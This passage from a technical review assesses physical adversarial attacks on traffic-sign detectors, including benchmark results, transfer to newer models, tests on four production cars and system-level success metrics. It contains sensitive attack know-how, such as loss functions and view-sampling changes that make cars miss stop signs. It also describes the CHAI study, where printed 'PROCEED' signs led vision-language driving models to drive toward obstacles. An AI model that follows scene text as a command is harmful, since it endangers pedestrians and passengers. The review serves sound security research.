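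| Patch | Faster R-CNN, synthetic | Faster R-CNN, REAP-S | YOLOF, synthetic | YOLOF, REAP-S | DINO, synthetic | DINO, REAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 in | 73.1% | 39.2% | 88.6% | 38.9% | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 in | 88.3% | 56.1% | 91.1% | 52.8% | 72.6% | 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 in | 99.6% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 86.1% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

Attacks succeeded more often in the synthetic scenes in every case. The gap was especially wide for stop signs, where the smallest patch fooled Faster R-CNN on 97.5% of the synthetic signs but only 27.7% of the real ones.

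Lighting explains part of the difference. When the group left out the lighting step, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the geometry had a smaller effect.

Another likely reason is that the synthetic test uses the same drawing of the sign to compute and test the patch, changing only the background and placement. On REAP-S, the patch has to work on signs with wear, light and camera angles that were not used in the optimization. The comparison therefore combines more realistic rendering with a harder task, and the group did not measure how much each contributes.

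The synthetic results are also a poor guide to which signs are most vulnerable. Against Faster R-CNN, the smallest patch succeeded on 84.8% of large rectangles and 50.8% of medium ones in the synthetic scenes, but on 10.2% of large rectangles and 34.0% of medium ones in REAP-S. Changing the range of rotations in the synthetic benchmark moved the success rate by 20 to 40 percentage points for many signs.

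The REAP-S averages give each class the same weight, although the benchmark has 7,971 circles and only 317 small diamonds. Against Faster R-CNN, the smallest patch succeeded on 26.2% of circles and 89.1% of small diamonds. Weighting the classes by their number of signs would lower the average success rate from 39.2% to roughly 32%. Small diamonds may be easy targets because the rules count reporting a small diamond as a large one as an error, even though the sign's meaning need not change.

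On the main 100-class version of REAP, the smallest patch raised the share of missed or mislabeled signs by 11 to 18 percentage points, such as from 4.3% to 15.4% on Faster R-CNN. The paper's text gives a rise of 8 to 12 points for REAP-S, but its table shows 23 to 32. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks on signs are less effective than people had believed.

That conclusion depends on the size of the patch. With the largest size, two 10 by 20 inch patches, the detectors missed or mislabeled 50% to 73% of signs on the main version of REAP. The REAP group considers this size comparable to the earlier stickers by Eykholt's and Zhao's groups. But the three patch sizes cover about 9%, 19% and 37% of a 36-inch stop sign, and the earlier stickers covered 20% to 25%, which is closer to the middle size. At the middle size, the average success rate on REAP-S was 38% to 56%, so REAP doesn't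 contradict the earlier finding that stickers of this size can often fool a detector whose weights the attacker knows.

A better attack might also do better on the benchmark, and the group acknowledges that more than 5 or 50 photographs per class could help the attacker. They tried adding random color changes and noise during the optimization, but this made almost no difference. Training the detectors on patched signs lowered the attack's success rates much further.

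### Edge patches on cropped signs

Cropped-sign classifiers remain popular targets despite these newer benchmarks. In their 2023 survey, Pavlitska and colleagues found that most attacks on sign recognition still targeted classifiers, usually with LISA or GTSRB. *The Outline of Deception*, from December 2025, tests its TSEP-Attack on four classifiers, including the GTSRB-CNN design, which the researchers trained on TSRD, a Chinese dataset with 58 kinds of sign. They resized every crop to 128 by 128 pixels.

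TSEP-Attack changes only a ring along the edge of the sign and leaves the number or symbol alone. An image-segmentation model finds the sign's outline, the program draws a ring about 4% as wide as the image, and a neural network fills the ring with a pattern. The network learns to lower the classifier's score for the correct label, averaged over four random views, while keeping the ring's color close to that of its surroundings. Once the colors are close enough, it also matches the texture.

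The researchers tested the attack on 265 images that the classifiers had labeled correctly beforehand, five from each of 53 classes. They drew these images from both the training and validation parts of TSRD, so the classifiers had probably trained on some of them. The digital rates in the table are the highest that the attack reached during 100 rounds of training against each network, so they are somewhat optimistic. For the physical test, the researchers printed only the patterns computed against GTSRB-CNN that had transferred best to the other networks.

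| Network | Digital images, network attacked directly | Photographs of prints made for GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | 84.09% | 78.3% |
| MobileNetV3 | 91.95% | 43.3% |
| ResNet18 | 89.23% | 46.7% |
| ResNet50 | 80.08% | 51.7% |

They printed whole signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. All four networks classified the clean prints correctly from these positions, so the errors came from the patterns. The transfer rates are high for an untargeted attack, where any wrong label is a success, but the patterns were selected in a way that favored high rates.

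The success rate changed little with angle but fell with distance. The researchers attribute the fall partly to the small prints, but resolution alone probably doesn't explain it. In a photograph 3,072 pixels wide with a 65-degree field of view, an A4 page 1.5 m away would be about 340 pixels wide, far more than the 128 the classifier uses. Focus, light or cropping may have contributed.

As with the A4 prints in the July 2017 study, 1.5 m corresponds to about 5.4 m from a full-size sign, so the success rate was already falling at distances where a moving car has almost passed the sign. From 20 m, the car camera in the earlier example would record the sign as 38 pixels wide and the ring as about 1.5 pixels wide. The test doesn't show whether the pattern would still work at that size.

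### From a success rate to one sign on a road

A success rate measured across many signs doesn't show how often a driver's car would miss a single sign over a few seconds. The 27.7% success rate on REAP-S octagons could mean that the patch always works on about a quarter of stop signs and never on the rest, or that it works on every stop sign in about a quarter of the frames. In the first case, a car would miss about one stop sign in four. In the second, if the errors were independent, the chance of missing the sign in ten frames in a row would be about three in a million. Vistas generally shows each sign only once, so the REAP result is consistent with both cases.

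The distance from the camera to each sign is also unknown in Vistas. A success rate that includes both nearby and distant signs doesn't measure whether a car would recognize a patched sign in time to brake, and it doesn't account for software that tracks signs from frame to frame.

Datasets are much better than separate road tests for comparing models, because road tests differ in their signs, cameras and weather. Hingun and colleagues tested three detectors on the same several hundred real signs. With the smallest patch, the attack succeeded on 27.7% of octagons against Faster R-CNN, 18.6% against YOLOF and 2.0% against DINO. This ranking applies only to the versions they trained.

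Cropped datasets allow similar comparisons between classifiers. Researchers need several views of each sign in its surroundings to predict what happens as a vehicle approaches it. The partly labeled images in the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset include such views, but they lack the outlines that REAP uses to fit a patch.

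## Tests against newer sign detectors

Most of the physical tests described so far used Faster R-CNN, YOLO v2 or YOLO v3, often in versions trained on COCO. The evidence that their attack methods still work when rerun against a newer detector's weights is much stronger than the evidence that the original prints still work unchanged.

### Four attacks on YOLOv5

In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) attacked a YOLOv5 detector they had trained on TT100K, a collection of Chinese street scenes. They kept only the 50 most common kinds of sign, because half of the 150 kinds that appeared in the collection had fewer than ten images each. The detector therefore had to tell one speed limit from another.

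YOLOv5 predicts three boxes per cell on grids of 20 by 20, 40 by 40 and 80 by 80 cells. That makes 25,200 boxes, about 14 times as many as in YOLO v2. Most of them cover background or a fragment of the sign, so the group computed the loss from only a few. The hiding attack uses the ten most confident boxes among those whose intersection over union with the sign exceeds 0.5. The other attacks use the one to three boxes that best match the sign's position.

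In the table, $P$ is the probability that a box contains an object, and $V_{40}$ is the confidence in the label "speed limit 40".

| Attack | Starting point | Goal | Loss for each selected box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Speed limit 40 | No detection | $1/(1-P)$ |
| Appearing | Random pixels | "Speed limit 5" | $1/(P\,V_{5})$ |
| Untargeted | Speed limit 40 | Any other sign | $1/P+1/(1-V_{40})$ |
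| Targeted | Speed limit 40 | "Speed limit 60" | $1/P+1/V_{60}$, plus a term against other labels |

The fractions make the loss largest for boxes where the attack is failing. In the hiding attack, a box with $P=0.9$ has a loss of 10, while one with $P=0.1$ has a loss of 1.1. In both mislabeling attacks, the term $1/P$ keeps the sign detectable, so the detector reports a wrong sign instead of nothing. All the attacks except the appearing one also penalize the squared difference from a normal sign.

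The extra term in the targeted loss seems to contain a misprint. As printed, it penalizes every label except the true one ("speed limit 40"), including the target ("speed limit 60"). The text describes the opposite, so the exception was presumably meant for the target label.

Jia and colleagues optimized over random views, as in EOT. They also blurred some views to imitate the shake of a camera in a moving car, and lowered the resolution to imitate distance. The sign was 1% to 10% as wide as the picture in a fifth of the views and 10% to 50% in the rest. In a picture 640 pixels wide, the smaller range is 6 to 64 pixels. With more small signs, which should have helped at long range, the optimization had trouble finding a direction in which to improve and sometimes failed to converge.

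This mix favors close views. If the camera from the earlier example supplied a frame shrunk to 640 pixels, a sign 60 cm wide would be 64 pixels wide at 4.7 m, and four fifths of the simulated views would show it from closer than that. (A sharper camera, or software that searches the frame in tiles, would move this distance outward.)

### Results outdoors and from a car

The group had the signs made to the size and material standards for real signs. They filmed the signs from up to 30 m away and up to 60 degrees to either side, in sun, under cloud and at night. For the drive-by test, they drove toward the signs at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day. The last column of the table gives some of the weakest results from the other outdoor tests.

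| Attack | Drive-by frames | Drive-by success rate | Weak spot in the other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 824 | 96.5% | About 50% at 25–30 m, straight on, cloudy |
| Appearing | 630 | 60.5% | Almost no success beyond 25 m by day |
| Untargeted | 525 | 90.5% | Under 20% at 25–30 m, from the side, cloudy |
| Targeted | 645 | 92.9% | 3% at 25–30 m, straight on, sunny |

The targeted attack's success rate in the drive-by test looks too high to be consistent with the other results. When the sign was filmed straight on in the sun, the attack succeeded in 54% of frames at 20 to 25 m and 3% at 25 to 30 m. Even if it had succeeded in every closer frame, the average over the whole approach would be about 76%.

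The choice of which frames to count probably explains much of the gap. For the two mislabeling attacks, Jia and colleagues counted only frames in which YOLOv5 labeled the clean sign correctly, which it often failed to do beyond 25 m. Leaving out that stretch raises the possible average to about 91%, so the 92.9% mostly reflects results within 25 m of the sign. A different sign height may also have contributed, since raising the sign from 1.5 to 5.5 m increased the targeted success rate at 25 to 30 m from 3% to 57%.

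Night had mixed effects. The appearing attack did best in the dark at 10 to 20 m but rarely worked within 10 m, and the targeted attack almost always failed there. The group attributes the night-time failures of several attacks to light reflecting off the sign and covering the pattern.

At 30 frames per second, one pass at these speeds would yield 108 to 162 frames, so each drive-by rate probably comes from three to eight passes. The hiding rate is well above the 72% that Zhao and colleagues measured against YOLO v3 on a straight road at 30 km/h. However, Jia's pattern covers the whole sign, while Zhao's stickers covered at most a quarter of it, so the higher rate doesn't mean YOLOv5 is easier to fool.

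### Transfer from YOLOv5

Pavlitska and colleagues list Jia's work as a black-box attack, but Jia's group used the model's weights when attacking YOLOv5. The black-box evidence comes from testing the same signs on other detectors, which the group had trained on the same TT100K images. The group filmed these signs straight on from up to 30 m.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
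|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Appearing | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |
| Untargeted | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Targeted | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |

Jia and colleagues give a convincing reason for the difference between the rows. A pattern that hides a sign only has to destroy the features a detector uses, but an appearing or targeted pattern has to imitate the features of another sign, and other detectors may use different features.

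Their explanation for the columns is less convincing. They say that RetinaNet and CenterNet differ more from YOLOv5 in structure and are worse at finding small signs. But hiding worked better on CenterNet than on any other model in the table. Under the group's formula, hiding succeeds only if the detector also finds the clean sign. CenterNet's 97.6% rate would then mean that it found the clean sign in at least 97.6% of the frames out to 30 m, which doesn't fit a detector that is weak at long range. If they instead counted every frame in which CenterNet missed the altered sign, some of the successes may be frames in which it would have missed the clean sign too.

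The shared training images also make this test easier than an attack on an unknown system. When the group drove a new 2021 car past the hiding and untargeted signs, the car didn't display the speed limit of 40. However, rebuilt versions of the hiding attack later failed on all four cars in another group's test.

### Old attacks repeated on newer detectors

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* includes the closest replication of the earlier attacks. The researchers rebuilt three hiding attacks: the 2018 stickers for YOLO v2, Zhao's stickers for YOLO v3 and Jia's attack on YOLOv5. With no public code available, they followed the papers and consulted the original groups. Using each paper's model and distances, they measured success rates close to the published ones for the 2018 stickers (60.5% vs. 63.5% published) and Jia's attack (98.7% vs. 98.8%), but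 much higher for Zhao's stickers (84.5% vs. 60.5%).

They then printed patterns for stop signs and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 m. Jia's method, run against YOLOv5 with access to its weights, hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 m, 13.6% at 10 to 15 m, 3.1% at 15 to 20 m and 74.5% at 25 to 30 m. The average over all distances was 47.5%, about half the rate the same researchers had measured in Jia's own set-up. The change from a speed limit sign to a stop sign may have mattered, as may the use of stickers instead of a pattern over the whole sign. The recovery beyond 20 m may partly reflect the detector's ordinary trouble with small signs. (The YOLO v2 rates in this test match the 2023 roadside measurements by Wang and colleagues to the decimal, so they are not a second measurement.)

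To measure transfer, the researchers averaged the results over six detectors: YOLOv8, two versions of Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, and the transformers DETR and YOLOS. A transformer uses attention, a step that combines information from all parts of the image directly instead of passing it between neighboring areas layer by layer. The 2018 attack hid the stop sign in 42.6% of frames on average, Zhao's in 38.9% and Jia's in 35.7%.

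These averages don't show how each newer detector did. An average of about 40% could mean that all six missed the sign in two frames out of five, or that two or three almost always missed it and the others almost always found it. All three attacks also succeeded more often beyond 15 m than within 5 m, as one would expect if some of the misses had nothing to do with the pattern.

In the simulated test by Ma and colleagues, Zhao's stop-sign poster had a success rate of 0.5% on YOLOv5, 3.0% on YOLOv11 and 4.3% on DETR when it was 60 to 150 pixels wide in the picture. This is good evidence that the old poster transfers poorly to those models, but it doesn't show that they would resist a poster computed for them.

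Ma's new attack, which uses posters generated by a text-to-image model, transferred far better. In the test with printed posters, YOLOv11 reported a stop sign in at least 95% of frames up to 15 m, 87% at 15 to 20 m and 41% at 20 to 25 m. DETR did so in at least 96% of frames at every distance up to 30 m.

The table brings together the sign tests on newer detectors. The rates for attacks of different kinds are not directly comparable.

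| Attack | Old or new | Detector | Training data | Access to weights | Medium | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia, hiding | New in 2022 | YOLOv5 | TT100K | Yes | Printed | 96.5% |
| Jia, hiding, rebuilt | Old | YOLOv5 | COCO | Yes | Printed | 47.5% |
| Three hiding attacks, rebuilt | Old | YOLOv8, DETR, YOLOS and three others | COCO | No | Printed | 35.7% to 42.6% |
| Zhao, appearing | Old | YOLOv11 | COCO | No | Digital | 3.0% |
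| Zhao, appearing | Old | DETR | COCO | No | Digital | 4.3% |
| Ma, appearing | New in 2025 | YOLOv11 | COCO | No | Printed | 81% |
| Ma, appearing | New in 2025 | DETR | COCO | No | Printed | 99% |

### Which design changes might matter

Detectors differ in many ways, so researchers can rarely attribute a lower attack success rate on a newer model to one cause. To isolate a cause, they would have to change one part of a detector, retrain it on the same images and compute a new attack against it. None of the comparisons below does this.

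Many older detectors compute each box as a correction to a reference box, or anchor. Anchor-free detectors such as CenterNet and YOLOv8 predict an object's position and size directly. In Jia's tests, the hiding signs worked as well on CenterNet as on detectors with anchors. The targeted signs never worked on CenterNet, but they almost never worked on RetinaNet either, which has anchors. These results don't support the idea that a pattern tuned to one type of detector would fail on the other.

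A detector that searches several grids at once has more chances to find a sign whose boxes an attacker is trying to suppress. An attacker can still hide the sign, since YOLO v3 and YOLOv5 both search three grids and both failed to detect the sign in most frames. The idea that searching several grids forces the attacker to use a bolder pattern is conjecture.

Attention might help a detector recognize a stickered sign from the junction around it, or it might let a small patch disturb the detector's output for the whole scene. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) reports digital attacks on DETR and its variants, in which even the one-step fast gradient sign method substantially degraded detection. The paper concludes that attention gives no extra protection, though it didn't test printed signs.

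The REAP benchmark tests adversarial patches on traffic signs against three detectors, one of which, DINO, is a transformer. The smallest patch fooled DINO less often than it fooled Faster R-CNN, but this advantage disappeared with the largest patches.

Attention may matter more for transfer between detectors. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches that hide pedestrians. Those computed against YOLO models worked on Deformable DETR, a later variant of DETR, in 16% to 62% of cases, while those computed against Deformable DETR worked on YOLO models in about 74%. If patches on signs transfer the same way, an attacker who doesn't know the target model would do better to compute them against a transformer. The paper attributes the difference to the detectors' final layers and training objectives, but comparing whole models can't confirm that.

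Training methods may have changed as much as architecture. Detectors now learn from images that software has cropped, recolored or combined (augmentation), and a model that has seen many partly hidden signs might depend less on any one area of a sign. In *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), patches beside traffic lights fooled YOLOv7 slightly more often than YOLOv8. The paper attributes this to YOLOv8's better augmentation and stronger regularization (techniques that keep a model from fitting its training images too closely). This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways.

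*Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) describes a test of 280 patches, designed to hide people, on 28 detectors. The recent models YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 resisted the patches best. But patches computed against the larger versions of these models also transferred best to other detectors.

### Driving models that read text

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to decide what the car should do. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked one such system, DriveLM, by digitally adding signs with readable commands to street photographs, such as "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing. With GPT-4o as the model, DriveLM gave the attacker's chosen decision in 81.8% of tests. On new photographs the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With InternVL, an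 open model, it rose only from 33.1% to 51.3%. The group also tested printed signs on a small robot car, where a command attached to the obstacle ahead raised GPT-4o's rate of wrong "proceed" decisions from 4.3% to 87.8%. GPT-4o's explanation on the robot correctly included the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but gave the sign's words, "PROCEED ONWARD", as a reason to drive on. A perturbed sign makes a detector miss or mislabel an object, whereas these signs work because the model follows text in the scene as an instruction. The attacker therefore needs a persuasive phrase more than a precise pattern of pixels, and phrases in Spanish and Chinese also worked. Appearance still had some effect, as "Proceed" failed in one color scheme and succeeded in another. A detector that outputs only boxes and labels cannot follow a command, so the 81.8% rate doesn't show how easily a sticker would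 fool it.

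## Published attacks tried on commercial cars

Carmakers don't publish the weights of their sign detectors, so attacks on their cars have to transfer from another model. Earlier groups had each tried this on one production car, as Jia's group did with its speed limit signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports tests on four cars. Researchers from UC Irvine and Drexel University presented the paper at a security conference in 2025. Ningfei Wang led both this study and the 2023 roadside test of the older stop-sign attacks.

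### Three attacks on four cars

The group used its rebuilt versions of the hiding attacks by Eykholt, Zhao and Jia, the only ones with published evidence that a printed pattern transfers to other models. It chose hiding attacks over appearing attacks because a system that misses signs no longer does its job. It computed each attack against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign.

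The group tested four of these five cars: a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, all from 2023, and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson. It agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four, and labels them C1 to C4. C1 recognizes only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize only speed limit signs, and C2 recognizes both. Three attacks, two models and five combinations of car and sign make 30 tests, and the group ran each one three times.

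The researchers drove on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, with the sign beside the lane as American rules require. Each run started about 50 m away, too far for the car to detect a clean sign. They drove at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof.

The group could not count frames because the cars don't show what they detect in each one, so it judged each run by the dashboard. All three cars that recognize speed limits display a new limit only when they are halfway past the sign, where the limit takes effect. C2 displays a stop sign until it has passed the sign. The attack failed if the car displayed the correct sign when the driver needed it (for a stop sign, before the car had passed it) and succeeded otherwise.

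All the cars displayed the clean signs in every run. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, in which an attack hid the sign. The second column is the transfer rate that the study attributes to the original paper.

| Attack | Published transfer rate | Computed against | C1, stop | C2, stop | C2, speed limit | C3, speed limit | C4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt | 18.9% | YOLOv5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
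| Eykholt | 18.9% | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhao | 46.1% | YOLOv5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhao | 46.1% | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jia | 89.8% | YOLOv5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jia | 89.8% | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two patterns hid the stop sign from C2 every time, and none of the other 28 tests succeeded. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

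That average describes none of the cars well. An attacker could have hidden a stop sign from C2 with two of the six patterns, and printing all six is cheap. C2 displayed the stop sign in all 12 runs with the other four patterns, so it doesn't miss every stop sign that has stickers on it. The two methods that worked on C2's stop sign failed on its speed limit sign and on every other car.

The published transfer rates did not predict which attacks worked on these cars. Jia's attack had by far the highest rate but never worked, while Eykholt's had the lowest and worked on C2. Neither of the two models was a better choice for computing a pattern.

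With only three runs per test, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with a rate as high as 63%. The evidence that these attacks rarely transfer comes from the many failures combined, and is much weaker for any one car and pattern.

### How the cars remember a sign

The group investigated why the cars did so much better than the detectors in earlier papers, and found that most of the cars keep a detected sign in memory after it is out of view. To test this, they parked the car, displayed a sign to it at the roadside for one or three seconds and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where the sign had been.

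C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. The speed limit appeared on the display when the car passed the spot where the sign had been, and C2 kept displaying the stop sign until the car had passed that spot. This happened in all three runs of every variant, even when the sign had been visible for one second and gone for 60. C1 never did this with its stop sign.

Ordinary object tracking keeps a lost object for up to about three seconds, according to the study, so it can't explain a memory that lasts a minute. The display also changed at the right place rather than after a fixed delay, which shows that the car stores a position as well as a label. The researchers call this spatial memorization. They inferred it from the dashboard, without access to the software, but it is hard to explain otherwise why a speed limit appeared beside an empty spot on a parking roof.

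Memory makes hiding a sign harder because the car needs to detect it only once, while the attack has to prevent detection during the whole approach. The study calls memory one possible major factor behind the low success rate. The results by car fit this only partly, since all six patterns failed on C1, which has no such memory, and the only car that any pattern fooled does have one. Poor transfer between models must explain the failures on C1 and may explain most of the others. The researchers could not separate the two causes because the cars don't show in how many frames they detected the attacked sign.

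### Five frames and three rules

Suppose a car records five frames of a sign, and an attack has a 60% chance of succeeding in each, independently of the others. The attack's overall chance of success depends on how the car combines the frames.

If the car goes with the majority, the attack needs at least three of the five frames:

$$10\cdot 0.6^3\cdot 0.4^2+5\cdot 0.6^4\cdot 0.4+0.6^5\approx 0.68 .$$

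If a single detection stores the sign, a hiding attack has to succeed in all five frames, and an appearing attack in only one:

$$\text{hiding: } 0.6^5\approx 0.08,\qquad\qquad \text{appearing: } 1-0.4^5\approx 0.99 .$$

An attack that succeeds in 60% of frames can therefore fool the car 68%, 8% or 99% of the time. The early papers assumed a majority vote, under which the hiding attack succeeds far more often than it does with memory.

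The study's system-level metrics extend this to the car's whole approach to a sign. Let $d$ be the distance over which the detector can find a clean sign, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the shortest time in which the car can store a sign. The approach then contains $m=d/(vt)$ segments, each just long enough for the car to store the sign once. At 30 mph, a car that needs half a second to store a sign has about 4.5 segments in 30 m.

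Researchers usually measure success rates in $n$ distance ranges, such as every 5 m, which don't match these segments. Each range covers $m/n$ segments on average, so its success rate $f_i$ enters the product $m/n$ times:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n},\qquad\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{m/n}.$$

SysHA is the estimated chance that a hiding attack succeeds over the whole approach, and SysAA is the same for an appearing attack. If an attack never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half, its average success rate is 50%, but its SysHA is 0% if it is a hiding attack and its SysAA is 100% if it is an appearing attack.

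At equal success rates, SysAA can never be lower than SysHA, since an attack that succeeds in every segment also succeeds in at least one. If the rate is $x$ in all $m$ segments, the gap is

$$1-(1-x)^m-x^m .$$

The gap is widest at $x=0.5$, where it reaches 50 percentage points for two segments and 93.8 for five. The study treats two to five segments as realistic because a sign is usually in view for at least two to five seconds and the cars could store a sign within a second. It reports a gap of "at least" 93.8 points, but this is the calculated maximum for five segments, not a measurement on cars. More segments would raise the maximum. With five segments and a success rate of 90%, the gap is 41 points.

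#### Why real frames are not independent

Both the five-frame example and the metrics multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the results in different frames are independent. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, as in the ShapeShifter videos, so a pattern that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next. In the extreme case, if all five frames always had the same result, the success rate would be 60% for the majority vote, the hiding attack and the appearing attack.

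Real drives toward a sign fall somewhere between these cases. When errors persist from frame to frame, hiding a sign is easier than SysHA suggests, and making a fake sign appear is harder than SysAA suggests. Measuring each distance range separately shows how the success rate changes with distance, but not whether a pattern that works at 25 m also works at 10 m in the same drive. Recording the longest run of missed frames in each drive would show this directly.

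#### The effect of driving at 5 mph

The formula also suggests that the low speed of the rooftop test made the attacks less likely to succeed than they would be at normal speed. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph, but less than four seconds at 30 mph. Suppose the car needs one second to store a sign and an attack has a 90% chance of succeeding in each one-second segment. By the formula, the attack would hide the sign in 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. The difference would be smaller if errors persisted from one segment to the next, but some patterns that failed on the roof might still have worked at normal speed.

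### Earlier results recalculated

The group also calculated SysHA for the printed stop-sign patterns described in the previous section. They knew that one second is enough to store a sign but had not tested shorter times, so they averaged over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. They also averaged over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The transfer columns are averages over the six newer detectors.

| Hiding attack | Frames, model attacked | SysHA, model attacked | Frames, transfer | SysHA, transfer |
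|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

On this measure, two of the three attacks almost never work, even when the attacker has the detector's weights. Zhao's attack lost the least because its success rate was at least 56% in every range. Eykholt's stickers hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 m but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 m, and one rate that low is enough to make the product of the rates small.

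The exact values depend heavily on the unknown storage time. Applying the formula directly to the rates for Eykholt's stickers at 30 mph gives 15% for a storage time of one second and 2% for half a second.

For the Eykholt and Jia attacks, SysHA is higher on the six other detectors than on the original model, although the rate per frame is lower. The six detectors probably differ a lot in how often they miss the signs. If all six had missed Eykholt's sign at the average rate in each range, SysHA would have been below the original model's 6.6%. A few detectors that missed the sign nearly all the time would explain the actual figure of 14.5%. Cars may differ in the same way, with C2 as the vulnerable one.

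Appearing attacks move the other way. On the model that Zhao's group attacked, the rebuilt poster produced a false stop sign in 29.1% of frames, but its SysAA is 87.6%. By frames, Zhao's hiding stickers are three times as effective as the poster, while on the system-level metrics they are about half as effective. (The 29.1% is also far below the 91.7% that Zhao's group measured outdoors.)

The group also ran the comparison missing from Zhao's study, testing an appearing poster with and without the nested center. Within 25 m, nesting raised the per-frame success rate from 67.6% to 82.8%, but it raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%. The group calls the benefit almost negligible. That may understate it, because SysAA counts a false sign stored 5 m away the same as one stored 20 m away. Nesting raised the success rate at 15 to 20 m from 66.9% to 88.3%, and a car that detects the false sign earlier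 has more room to brake for it.

In a news release, UC Irvine (2025) quotes Wang as saying that memory makes spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The study supports this only with the calculation above, because its tests on cars covered only hiding. The test of Ma's posters on two production cars is better evidence.

### Why the simulated car still stopped

An automated car has to brake for a stop sign, not just display it to the driver. In the 2023 simulation by Wang and colleagues, earlier attacks that hide the sign never made the car cross the stop line, largely because of the software that tracks objects from frame to frame.

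With the settings of Apollo, Baidu's driving system, the tracker starts to follow an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. At 15 to 20 m, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake, YOLO v3 still detected the sign with Zhao's pattern in 90.4% of frames. If each frame has a 9.6% chance of a miss, the chance of missing six given frames in a row is less than one in a million. The attack worked much better at longer distances, but detecting the sign late made no difference as long as the car detected it before it had to brake.

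The result depends on how hard the car can brake. Wang and colleagues repeated the test of Jia's attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking rates. The car always stopped when braking at 6 m/s², but at 3.4 m/s² it crossed the line in 20% of runs with the Apollo settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. Stopping from 35 mph at the lower rate takes about 36 m, and YOLOv5 missed the attacked sign in at least 96% of frames beyond 30 m. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the car crossed the line with a clean sign and these settings, so the detector's short range may explain some of the violations.

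### What the system-aware attack changed

SysAdv, the group's own method, keeps the earlier attacks' loss functions and changes only the views used in the optimization.

The first change is that SysAdv picks each sign size in the simulated views as often as a camera in an approaching car would record it. Earlier attacks picked sizes uniformly from a range. At constant speed, the sign grows slowly at first and quickly at the end, and the number of frames in which it is $s$ pixels wide is proportional to $1/s^2$. The camera therefore records 25 times as many frames with the sign 20 pixels wide as with it 100 pixels wide.

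The second change limits the views to distances that matter. The lower limit is the braking distance, because a car that detects the sign any closer can't stop in time. The upper limit is roughly the farthest distance at which the detector finds a clean sign. In a simulated test of Eykholt's attack, narrowing the range of sign sizes from 30–416 pixels to 30–100 pixels raised the success rate at 10 to 15 m from 0% to 68.3%. The rate at 4 to 5 m fell from 98.6% to 6.7%, but this doesn't hurt the attack because those distances are shorter than the braking distance.

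Wang and colleagues tested the new stickers the same way as the old ones. The table gives the share of ten runs in which the car crossed the stop line. It covers only the combinations in which the car always stopped for a clean sign.

| Detector and attack | Speed | Original | New sizes only | New range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, Eykholt | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
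| YOLO v3, Jia | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3, Jia | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, Jia | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5, Jia | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5, Jia | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

Each change alone helped in some cases, but both together raised the average from 0% to about 72%. The attack worked better at higher speeds because the car has to detect the sign from farther away, where the stickers are most effective. At 25 mph, the first YOLOv5 stickers never worked, and the 10% result came from a version with an added total variation penalty.

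These percentages, too, assume that frames are independent. All the new patterns also required access to the detector's weights. The 2025 study did not try them on its four cars because it chose attacks that published work had already shown to transfer.

SysHA can underrate an attack that works, as the YOLOv5 stickers show. At 35 mph they made the car cross the line in all ten runs, yet YOLOv5 detected the sign in every frame at 5 to 10 m. A success rate of zero in one distance range brings SysHA to zero or close to it, so this attack would appear useless by that metric. Storing a detected sign in memory helps only if the car does so while it can still stop. A late detection does much less harm for a speed limit, which applies from the sign onward.

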